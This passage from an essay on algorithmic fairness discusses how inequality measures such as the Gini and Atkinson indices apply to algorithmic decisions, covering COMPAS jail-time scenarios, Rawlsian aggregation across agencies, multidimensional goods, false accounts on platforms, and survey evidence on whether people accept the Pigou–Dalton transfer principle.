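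Whether an award raises or lowers inequality depends on who is counted in the population. If inequality is measured by the variance, a small gain to one person raises it when that person's income is above the average and lowers it when their income is below. Suppose two people with incomes of 80 and 120 apply for a scholarship in a country where the average income is 50. A small award to the person with 80 reduces inequality between the applicants, but a small award to either of them increases inequality in the country as a whole.

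Kasy and Abebe turn this into a procedure for auditors, who estimate the average effect per person treated and multiply it by the share of the population that the algorithm treats. If a program makes decisions about 1,000 people in a city of a million, the multiplier is 0.001, so even a serious effect on applicants barely changes the city's measured inequality. The procedure can show which of two programs reduces inequality more, but a tiny change in the population's inequality is no evidence that a program is harmless to applicants.

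They also applied the approach to the COMPAS data, treating a score above 4 as a warning and estimating how scores affect time in jail. One scenario lowers Black defendants' scores by one point and raises white defendants' scores by one point. Another assumes perfect prediction.

| Scenario | Reoffended among those flagged (Black, white) | Racial gap in average jail time | Range of the middle half of jail times |
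|---|---|---|---|
| Scores adjusted by race | 67%, 55% | 12 days | 24 days |
| Actual scores | 64%, 60% | 24 days | 25 days |
| Perfect prediction | 100%, 100% | 23 days | 60 days |

Predictive parity improves with each scenario. Removing the adjustment doubles the racial gap in jail time, and perfect prediction then leaves the gap about the same but more than doubles the spread among all defendants. The estimates assume that defendants with the same recorded characteristics receive different scores only by chance, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption. Someone who thinks likely reoffenders should spend longer in jail may see nothing wrong with the wider spread.

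### Equal treatment after unequal histories

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, imagines a company that promotes whoever will add most to its profits. Its algorithm passes over two Black employees because it predicts that they will have children or elderly relatives to look after. An economist finds no bias, since the algorithm maximizes profits. Kasy argues that most definitions of fairness encode the decision-maker's interests in this way.

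He supports this with a theorem that if an employer's profits are close to what they would be with perfect knowledge of everyone's productivity, error rates and average merit must be nearly equal across groups, because such an employer makes hardly any mistakes. But real predictions are rarely that good. In Kasy's own example about police searches, officers who search exactly the right cars, given what they can see, find drugs in every car they search from one group and in three quarters of those they search from another. A decision-maker can therefore do as well as possible by its own objective and still fail the fairness test, which weakens the claim that the test encodes that objective.

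His point about unequal histories does not depend on the theorem. Suppose a job raises a person's welfare by 1, and past injustice has lowered the welfare of everyone in one group by 1. If the employer hires half of each group, the groups' average welfare still differs by 1. To close the gap through hiring alone, the employer would have to hire everyone in the disadvantaged group and nobody in the other.

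Few people would ask that of an employer. Kasy allows for a welfare function that gives some weight to the decision-maker's profits, which would not go that far. He also notes that any welfare function requires a decision about whose welfare counts: citizens, residents, everyone alive, future generations or animals.

### One system among many

Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, argues that an algorithm can satisfy Rawls's difference principle, his rule about the least advantaged, in every decision and still violate it across all the decisions taken together. Suppose two agencies serve the same two people. The first can give them 3 units each or 2 and 8, and the second can give them 3 each or 8 and 2. If each agency looks only at its own worst-off recipient, both choose 3 each, and each person ends up with 6. The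 unequal options would have given each person 10.

According to the Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics institute, Rawls applied his idea of fairness to the basic structure of society, which includes the constitution, the courts, property law, the economy and the family. He did not intend the difference principle for individual decisions. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a published response to Franke, suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a basic income may do more than adjusting algorithms.

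A designer can reply that a bank's lending program cannot tax anyone. The bank controls its own loans, may know little about what applicants receive elsewhere, and has no authority to correct the rest of society. This is a good reason not to hold the bank responsible for overall inequality, but a weaker reason to equalize the benefits it distributes, since doing so may make the total distribution worse.

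The designer could instead take everything else as given and compensate for it. With incomes of 10 and 50, an agency that did this would give all 10 of its units to the poorer person. Four such agencies would bring both people to 50. If a fifth and a sixth also looked only at the original incomes, the totals would become 60 and 50, then 70 and 50. Agencies that compensate therefore need to coordinate, or at least have up-to-date information about what others have given. A tax and benefit system is more likely to have that information than a single lender.

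How much one organisation should compensate for past inequality is also a political question. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, discusses how Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery in 2016. Amazon said it based the choice on cost and efficiency, but white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. Narayanan considers the result unjust because it perpetuates older inequalities. He argues that the public should decide how much of that history Amazon must remedy, and that scholars cannot settle the question because they could write a fairness definition to support almost any answer.

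### Several goods at once

Income can stand in for many things because people can spend it on what they lack. Care, meals and housing are often provided in kind, and a person may have more of one and less of another. Suppose Ana gets 2 hours of care and 1 meal, and Ben gets 1 hour and 2 meals. If an hour of care counts as 2 and a meal as 3, their totals are 7 and 8. Moving half an hour of care from Ana to Ben equalizes their care but changes their totals to 6 and 9, which increases overall inequality.

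The weights also determine whether a transfer narrows or widens the gap. If an hour counts as 3 and a meal as 2, Ana's total is 8 and Ben's is 7, so moving six minutes of care from her to him narrows the gap. With the original weights, the same transfer widens it. The transfer principle does not determine how to set the weights, just as it does not determine how to adjust hours for need.

Measuring each good separately avoids the weights but misses how the goods combine. If Ben gets the larger amount of both, one person still has 1 hour and the other 2, and likewise for meals. An index for care and an index for meals would not change, but the totals would be 5 and 10. Foster and Lokshin (2024), in *Multidimensional and Specific Inequalities*, describe two axioms that extend the transfer principle to such cases:

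- Inequality must not rise when people average their whole bundles, using the same proportions for every good.
- Inequality must not fall when someone rearranges the goods so that the same person has the least of everything, the next person has the next least, and so on.

A common way to measure inequality in several goods is to turn each person's bundle into one number and then apply an ordinary index. Foster and Lokshin prove that, under standard conditions, this method satisfies the averaging axiom only if the number is a weighted sum.

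If each person's bundle is summarized by its geometric mean, averaging two people's bundles can raise the inequality index. Suppose Ana has 4 hours and 1 meal, Ben has 2 hours and 2 meals, and Cam has 1 hour and 4 meals. The geometric mean is 2 for all three, so the index is zero. If Ana and Ben average their bundles, each has 3 hours and 1.5 meals, with a geometric mean of about 2.12, while Cam's is still 2. The index rises even though Ana and Ben now have identical bundles. A weighted sum avoids this problem because averaging two bundles also averages their totals.

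A weighted sum treats the goods as interchangeable at a fixed rate. If each meal has weight 3 and each hour of care has weight 2, a client with 4 meals and no care is as well off as one with 2 meals and 3 hours of care. That is implausible if the first client cannot get out of bed without help. The geometric mean handles this case better because it gives a score of zero to anyone who lacks one good entirely. Adopting the averaging axiom means giving up this advantage.

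Foster and Lokshin apply their method to surveys from Azerbaijan, giving income half of the weight and education and health a quarter each. Between 2016 and 2023, the combined Gini rose from 0.144 to 0.230. Growing inequality in income and education explains much of the increase. Average income also rose by about 60%, which made income, the most unequal of the three, a larger part of people's totals. The method requires numbers with a meaningful zero and equal steps, but the study uses people's ratings of their own health, which may have neither.

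### People, households and accounts

An index also needs a list of who or what receives the benefits. Suppose one musician has ten songs with 1 play each, and another has one song with 10 plays. The Gini is 0.41 across songs but zero across musicians. If the second musician is a band of five, counting by person gives a third value. A care agency must likewise choose between counting individuals and counting households. An index that treats one partner's hours as the other's disadvantage is a poor fit for a couple who share everything.

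An online platform may not know how many people use it. Yaish and colleagues study what happens to inequality measures when anyone can open several accounts under false names. Such accounts can make a distribution look more or less equal than it is, so the Gini computed from accounts is neither a lower nor an upper limit on the Gini among people. If two people have 15 and 5, and the richer one spreads the 15 over three accounts, an observer sees four accounts with 5 each. But if two people have 10 each and one of them splits it into 9 and 1, the observed Gini rises from 0 to 0.3.

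No index can satisfy the strict transfer principle and also be unaffected by such splits. Suppose one person holds everything. An observer might see two accounts with half each, or one with 90% and another with 10%. The transfer principle requires a higher index value for the uneven pair, but an index unaffected by splitting must have the same value for both pairs, because the same person owns everything.

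Any list of amounts could belong to one person, so an index that doesn't change when a person splits their holdings across accounts must give that list the same value as a single account holding the total. Yaish and colleagues show that such an index can depend only on the total. It meets anonymity and the weak transfer principle, but only because it doesn't depend on how the total is distributed. If it also meets scale invariance or replication invariance, it has the same value for every distribution.

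This makes some published figures hard to interpret. Commentators have compared Bitcoin with North Korea because its Gini is 0.88, but that figure is calculated across addresses, and a Bitcoin website advises users to create a new address for every payment they receive. Audits of social media exposure also count accounts rather than people.

False accounts can change how an algorithm allocates resources, as well as how unequal the result appears. Suppose a platform divides 100 units equally among ten accounts, of which Ana controls one and Ben controls nine. The Gini coefficient across accounts is zero, but Ana gets 10 units and Ben gets 90. Yaish and colleagues describe people who do this for a living, opening many accounts to collect the rewards that cryptocurrency platforms pay to each user. Water-filling has the same weakness because it gives first to the accounts that hold the least,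 so people can gain priority by spreading their holdings across many accounts. Allocating in proportion to holdings removes the incentive to split them, but gives the most to those who already have the most.

Immunity to every possible split of one person into several accounts is a severe requirement. A Medicaid agency checks identities, so the axioms can work there as usual. For platforms that cannot check identities, Yaish and colleagues suggest looking for measures that stay approximately right when the number of false accounts is limited, though researchers have found that number hard to estimate.

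### Fair algorithms in unfair bureaucracies

Counting the right people and everything they have would still leave out much of what people complain about. Narayanan argues that fairness is a property of a whole decision-making system, including the officials who use an algorithm, the rules they follow and the society around them. He writes that looking for fairness in the algorithm's statistics alone is "effectively a category error".

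He gives the example of software that scores job applicants from recorded video interviews. Journalists found that one such tool scored the same video much higher when they added a bookshelf to the background. Employers mostly use these tools to hire for lower-paid work in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire psychologists or software engineers. The burden therefore falls on poorer workers, but a fairness metric that compares only the people a tool has scored cannot detect this. Kasy and Abebe's approach also covers people the tool never scores, so it could in principle detect the burden if the outcome includes the indignity of the process as well as pay.

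Other complaints concern procedure rather than distribution. In the Netherlands, an automated system helped officials accuse people of welfare fraud, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021. Narayanan treats this as one of many cases in which people could not appeal decisions based on flawed data. If nobody can appeal, access to appeals is perfectly equal. A welfare function could count the right to appeal as a benefit, but that would not explain why the state owes the right to each person it accuses.

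Narayanan also doubts that agencies can state their values in advance. He draws on Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators discover how much they value one goal against another only by choosing between particular policies. An official who has to set the parameter of an Atkinson index before seeing any allocations must do so without having made such choices. The official can partly address this by choosing between a few sample allocations and working out which parameter values fit those choices, but may still choose differently when a real case raises a consideration that the samples left out.

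The effect of an algorithm depends on the people who use it. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail decisions, release rates rose more for white defendants than for Black defendants statewide, but by similar amounts within the same county. The statewide difference arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban ones. Changing the formula to equalize the scores would not have addressed that cause.

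## Whether people accept the transfer principle

An official choosing an inequality index could ask the people it will affect which distributions they consider more unequal. Economists have asked students and the public such questions for several decades. Many of the answers violate the transfer principle, even when the questions are about income, which Pigou and Dalton devised the principle for.

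Amiel and Cowell (1992), in *Measurement of Income Inequality*, ran one of the first large surveys. They questioned 1,108 students in the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany, who knew some economics but had not taken a course on measuring inequality. The students had to say which of two lists of incomes was more unequal:

(1, 4, 7, 10, 13) or (1, 5, 6, 10, 13)

Amiel and Cowell asked students to compare two lists of incomes that differed only in that, in the second, the person with 7 had given 1 unit to the person with 4. Under the transfer principle, the second list is less unequal. Only 35% of the students agreed, while 42% thought it was more unequal and 22% saw no difference. When Amiel and Cowell described such a transfer in words, 60% said that inequality had fallen. Jancewicz reports these figures in *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined* and repeated the questionnaire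 with 132 Polish students. Of these, 38% agreed with the principle when the question used numbers and 55% when it used words.

Agreement with the transfer principle depends on who gives and who receives. Aymeric and Magdalou compare five later studies of students, all of which used starting incomes of 2, 5, 9, 20 and 30.

| Transfer of 1 unit | Result | Share agreeing with the principle |
|---|---|---|
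| Richest to poorest | 3, 5, 9, 20, 29 | 54% to 80% |
| Richest to second poorest | 2, 6, 9, 20, 29 | 47% to 71% |
| Second richest to second poorest | 2, 6, 9, 19, 30 | 40% to 58% |
| Middle person to second poorest | 2, 6, 8, 20, 30 | 33% to 58% |

In surveys of students, between 10% and 26% agreed with the transfer principle on every question. The lowest figure is from a 2004 paper by Amiel, Cowell and Slottje. *Why Do People Violate the Transfer Principle?* surveyed economics students at 17 US universities.

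### How far to trust the answers

Some of this disagreement may come from the questions. In the Polish sample, 23% agreed with the principle in both numbers and words, close to the roughly 21% expected if the two answers were unrelated. Jancewicz interviewed ten of the students, most of whom had contradicted themselves several times. Most of the ten had not noticed that a transfer turned the first list into the second. Some had looked at the gaps between incomes, which are all equal in (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) and unequal after the transfer. The question in words had made them think of a rich person giving to a poor one.

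Students also used "the same" to mean "I don't know". Some multiplied the incomes by 100 or 1,000 to make them more realistic, although not all of them believed that multiplying incomes leaves inequality unchanged.

But confusion does not explain everything. When Jancewicz pointed out the contradiction, some students gave up the principle and others changed their answer about the numbers, though both groups did so reluctantly. One student kept the principle but made an exception for this pair of lists. In the original survey, most students whose two answers differed did not want to change their first answer.

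### A representative sample

Aymeric and Magdalou tested whether people accept the transfer principle by surveying 1,028 people, chosen to represent the French population by sex, age, employment and income. Participants compared pairs of income distributions with the same total. Each distribution covered five people who differed only in income, which ranged from €2,000 to €18,000. In 40 questions, the second distribution differed from the first only by a transfer of €1,000 from a richer person to a poorer one. Participants could call either distribution less unequal, or tick "Equivalent" if they saw no difference or could not decide.

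Four more questions checked people's understanding by asking them to compare an unequal distribution with one that gave everybody €10,000. Only 448 people (44%) got all four right, and 20% got all four wrong. Someone guessing among three answers has a one-in-five chance of missing all four, so guessing alone could explain that many failures only if almost everyone had guessed. Too many people got all four right for that. Some people must have misread the question or ticked the same box every time.

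| Transfer | Everyone: less unequal | Equivalent | More unequal | Passed the checks: less unequal | Equivalent | More unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest to poorest | 45% | 38% | 17% | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| Someone else to poorest | 42% | 39% | 19% | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| Richest to someone else | 38% | 42% | 20% | 52% | 34% | 14% |
| Between two people in the middle | 32% | 46% | 22% | 39% | 42% | 18% |
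| All transfers | 38% | 42% | 20% | 52% | 34% | 14% |

(The paper's introduction gives 62% where its detailed results give 45%.)

The low acceptance rates refer to the strict form of the principle. An answer of "Equivalent" contradicts the strict form but not the weak one. For example, someone who judged inequality by the range would tick "Equivalent" for every transfer in the middle of the distribution. Only 20% of answers contradict the weak form, or 14% among people who passed the checks. But these figures overstate support for the weak form, because people who could not decide were also meant to tick "Equivalent".

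The experiment also included evenly spaced incomes, which had influenced the Polish students. Among people who passed the checks, 32% accepted transfers in the middle when the incomes were evenly spaced, compared with 41% to 43% for the other four starting distributions. The spacing may explain the difference, but so could practice, because everyone saw the evenly spaced incomes first.

In response to a question posed in words, 46% of participants agreed that a transfer to a poorer person always reduces inequality in society as a whole. Among those who found the questions clear, 57% agreed.

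### When the poorest person is left behind

Aymeric and Magdalou explain the usual objection with the earlier example of four people, in which a transfer changes incomes of 1, 2, 5 and 6 to 1, 3, 4 and 6. The two people involved are now closer together, but the poorest person is 2 units behind the next poorest instead of 1, and the richest person has given nothing. Someone may therefore accept that the transfer reduces inequality between the giver and the recipient but deny that it reduces inequality in the group.

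Chateauneuf and Moyes (2005) looked for an alternative in *Measuring Inequality Without the Pigou–Dalton Condition*. They keep equalizing transfers but restrict who may take part. One version requires everyone poorer than a recipient to gain at least as much as the recipient. Another requires everyone richer than a giver to give at least as much as the giver. The most restrictive version, discussed earlier as a reply to Adler, requires both.

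The table applies each version to the four people. The last column is a weighted sum of their incomes, with a weight of 8 for the poorest person and weights of 4, 5 and 2 for the others, in order.

| Transfer | Incomes | Gini | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 0.321 | 53 |
| Ordinary | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 0.286 | 52 |
| Everyone poorer gains as much | 1.5, 2.5, 4, 6 | 0.268 | 54 |
| Everyone richer gives as much | 1, 3, 4.5, 5.5 | 0.268 | 53.5 |
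| Both | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.179 | 58 |

Every transfer in the table improves the Gini index. The weighted sum, used as a measure of welfare, improves with every transfer except the ordinary one, so it matches the views of someone who shares the objection.

Every index that meets the transfer principle also meets the three weaker conditions, because each restricted transfer is a series of ordinary ones. The Gini, Atkinson and generalized entropy indices therefore all qualify. The weaker conditions also admit measures that the principle excludes. For welfare functions that weight people by rank, the requirements are as follows:

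| Condition | Requirement on the weights |
|---|---|
| Transfer principle | Nobody has a larger weight than someone poorer |
| Everyone poorer gains as much | Nobody's weight exceeds the average weight of those poorer |
| Everyone richer gives as much | Nobody's weight is below the average weight of those richer |
| Both | The poorest person, the poorest two and so on always average at least the overall average |

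The weights 8, 4, 5 and 2 break the first requirement, because the third person's 5 is larger than the second person's 4, but they meet the other three. Some simple statistics meet only the last condition, such as the gap in euros between the incomes at the 90th and 10th percentiles. An ordinary transfer can widen this gap, but a transfer that meets both restrictions cannot.

A welfare function that adds up a power or a logarithm of each person's income cannot reflect the objection. Chateauneuf and Moyes showed that such a sum meets any of the weaker conditions only if the function is concave, and it then meets the transfer principle too. A designer who shares the objection therefore has to use weights based on rank. If those weights do not fall steadily from poorest to richest, the welfare function is no longer concave, and the methods described earlier are no longer guaranteed to find the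 best ranking.

### The median person and the Gini

Aymeric and Magdalou also estimated the rank weights that best fitted the answers of each person who passed the checks. They used two search algorithms, which gave quite different results for individuals. The estimated weights met the transfer principle for 10% of people with one algorithm and 36% with the other. They met the least demanding condition for about 76% of people with either algorithm.

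The medians, however, came close to the weights behind the Gini index. With five people, the weights are:

| | Poorest | Second | Third | Fourth | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Median, first algorithm | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Median, second algorithm | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

This supports the Gini as a compromise between people who disagree, but it doesn't show that the Gini describes what most of them think. Aymeric and Magdalou took the median at each point of the weighting curve separately, so it is possible that no participant had these weights. The first set of weights violates the transfer principle, because the fourth person's weight is larger than the second's and the third's.

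They also compared two simple formulas, one that weights people by rank and one that applies a power function to incomes, as the Atkinson index does. The rank formula fitted better for about 70% of participants. Its single parameter, which sets all the weights, had a median of 2.23 or 2.04, compared with 2 for the Gini. But the formula only allows weights that rise or fall steadily with rank, so it cannot represent someone who accepts transfers to the poorest and rejects those in the middle.

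### Effort, luck and chances

*Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021) reviews both questionnaires and laboratory experiments with real payments. In one experiment, students in Hannover ranked twelve income distributions. When they chose on behalf of others, 62% of their rankings agreed with the transfer principle and 72% with generalized Lorenz dominance. When a distribution had the higher generalized Lorenz curve but was more unequal in relative terms, students preferred it 80% of the time.

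Almost everyone in the research that Schokkaert and Tarroux review also cares why incomes differ. In an online experiment, one worker had $6 and another had nothing, and participants could redistribute the money at no cost. When luck had decided who got the $6, about 80% of Norwegians and 55% of Americans split it equally. When the more productive worker had earned it, only 35% of Norwegians split it equally, and more than 40% gave that worker $4 and the other $2. Americans most often either did the same or let the more productive worker keep all $6.

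These participants are rejecting anonymity more than the transfer principle, since the amounts are the same in both cases and only the reasons for them differ. Aymeric and Magdalou removed such reasons by describing five identical people. An algorithm's designer can't do that, so even someone who accepts the principle for identical people may object to applying it to borrowers with different repayment records.

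People also care about chances. In another experiment, a computer divided ten lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan households and participants divided ten more, knowing that one ticket would win $10. If the computer gave one household six tickets and the other four, a participant could equalize their chances by doing the reverse. Participants equalized the chances in more than 60% of their choices. Those who then learned that the winning ticket was among their own ten tended to switch to five each, which equalized the chances that remained. Since one household wins and the other loses either way, someone who judged only outcomes would have no reason to equalize chances at either stage. The results fit Diamond's view that a fair chance matters, but other experiments on ex ante and ex post fairness have had mixed results. In one, 43% of participants equalized expected payments and 14% sought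 equal outcomes.

None of these studies asked about algorithms. Of the goods they did ask about, health is the closest to those that algorithms distribute. Nearly all respondents reject adding up years of healthy life without regard to who gets them. Estimates of their aversion to inequality, on the scale of the Atkinson parameter, range from 1 to 10 when the questions mention only health. One study's estimate is 29 when the people in worse health are also poorer. If the same holds for hours of care, people will judge an allocation partly by what the clients already have.

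### What a majority can settle

Schokkaert and Tarroux point out that a view of justice is not right just because most people hold it, but they give two reasons to take people's answers seriously. First, a policy in a democracy needs public support, whatever its philosophical merits. Second, moral philosophers test principles against judgements, usually their own, about particular cases. If the philosopher is a well-paid professor, those judgements may be biased, and other people's can serve as a check. Amiel and Cowell (1999) asked whether economists keep their concept of inequality alive through "serial brainwashing" in their teaching.

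A defender of the principle can reply that people's answers are too unstable to serve as a check. A Finnish survey asked whether the government should tax people with high incomes to help those with low incomes if part of the money would be lost in the transfer. Most respondents said no even when about half the money would get through, which implies an Atkinson parameter below 0.5. But when the researchers asked them to choose between two wage distributions, their answers implied a parameter above 3. An agency that used surveys to choose the parameter could therefore justify almost any value in common use.

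The defender can also say that people are disagreeing about facts. Respondents may assume that the poorest person suffers from falling further behind the next one. If so, the transfer harms a third person, and Adler's argument does not apply because he requires that nobody else's well-being change. A designer could then keep the principle but apply it to well-being instead of income. However, people disagree about whether to count such losses. In an American survey, about half of respondents did not accept envy as a reason to compensate someone.

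How much the surveys matter depends on why one accepts the principle. They count heavily against defending it as part of what "inequality" means, because many people who understand the question use the word differently. Amiel and Cowell (1996) add in *Distributional Orderings and the Transfer Principle* that Pigou and Dalton's early work allowed several readings of the principle, and that modern theorists have concentrated on only one. The surveys count less against the arguments from diminishing returns and from people's claims. These arguments support the claim that a transfer makes things better, which can be true whether or not people would call the result less unequal.

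People don't readily accept the transfer principle when judging what makes a community better off. Amiel and Cowell asked 620 students which of two programmes would do so, and 47% of answers agreed with the principle when the question was posed in numbers, compared with 33% when it was posed in words.

A designer who does not want to rely on disputed transfers can check whether a decision needs them. In the earlier food charity example, the charity can turn every alternative into the recommended allocation of 2, 1 and 1 parcels by taking from one person and giving equally to the poorest. From (2, 2, 0), one parcel goes from Ben to Cam, and from (4, 0, 0), one parcel goes from Ana to each of the others. Someone who rejects transfers that leave the poorest behind can therefore still accept the charity's choice. The most restrictive condition would not be enough to support that choice, because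 from (2, 2, 0) it would require Ana to give as much as Ben.
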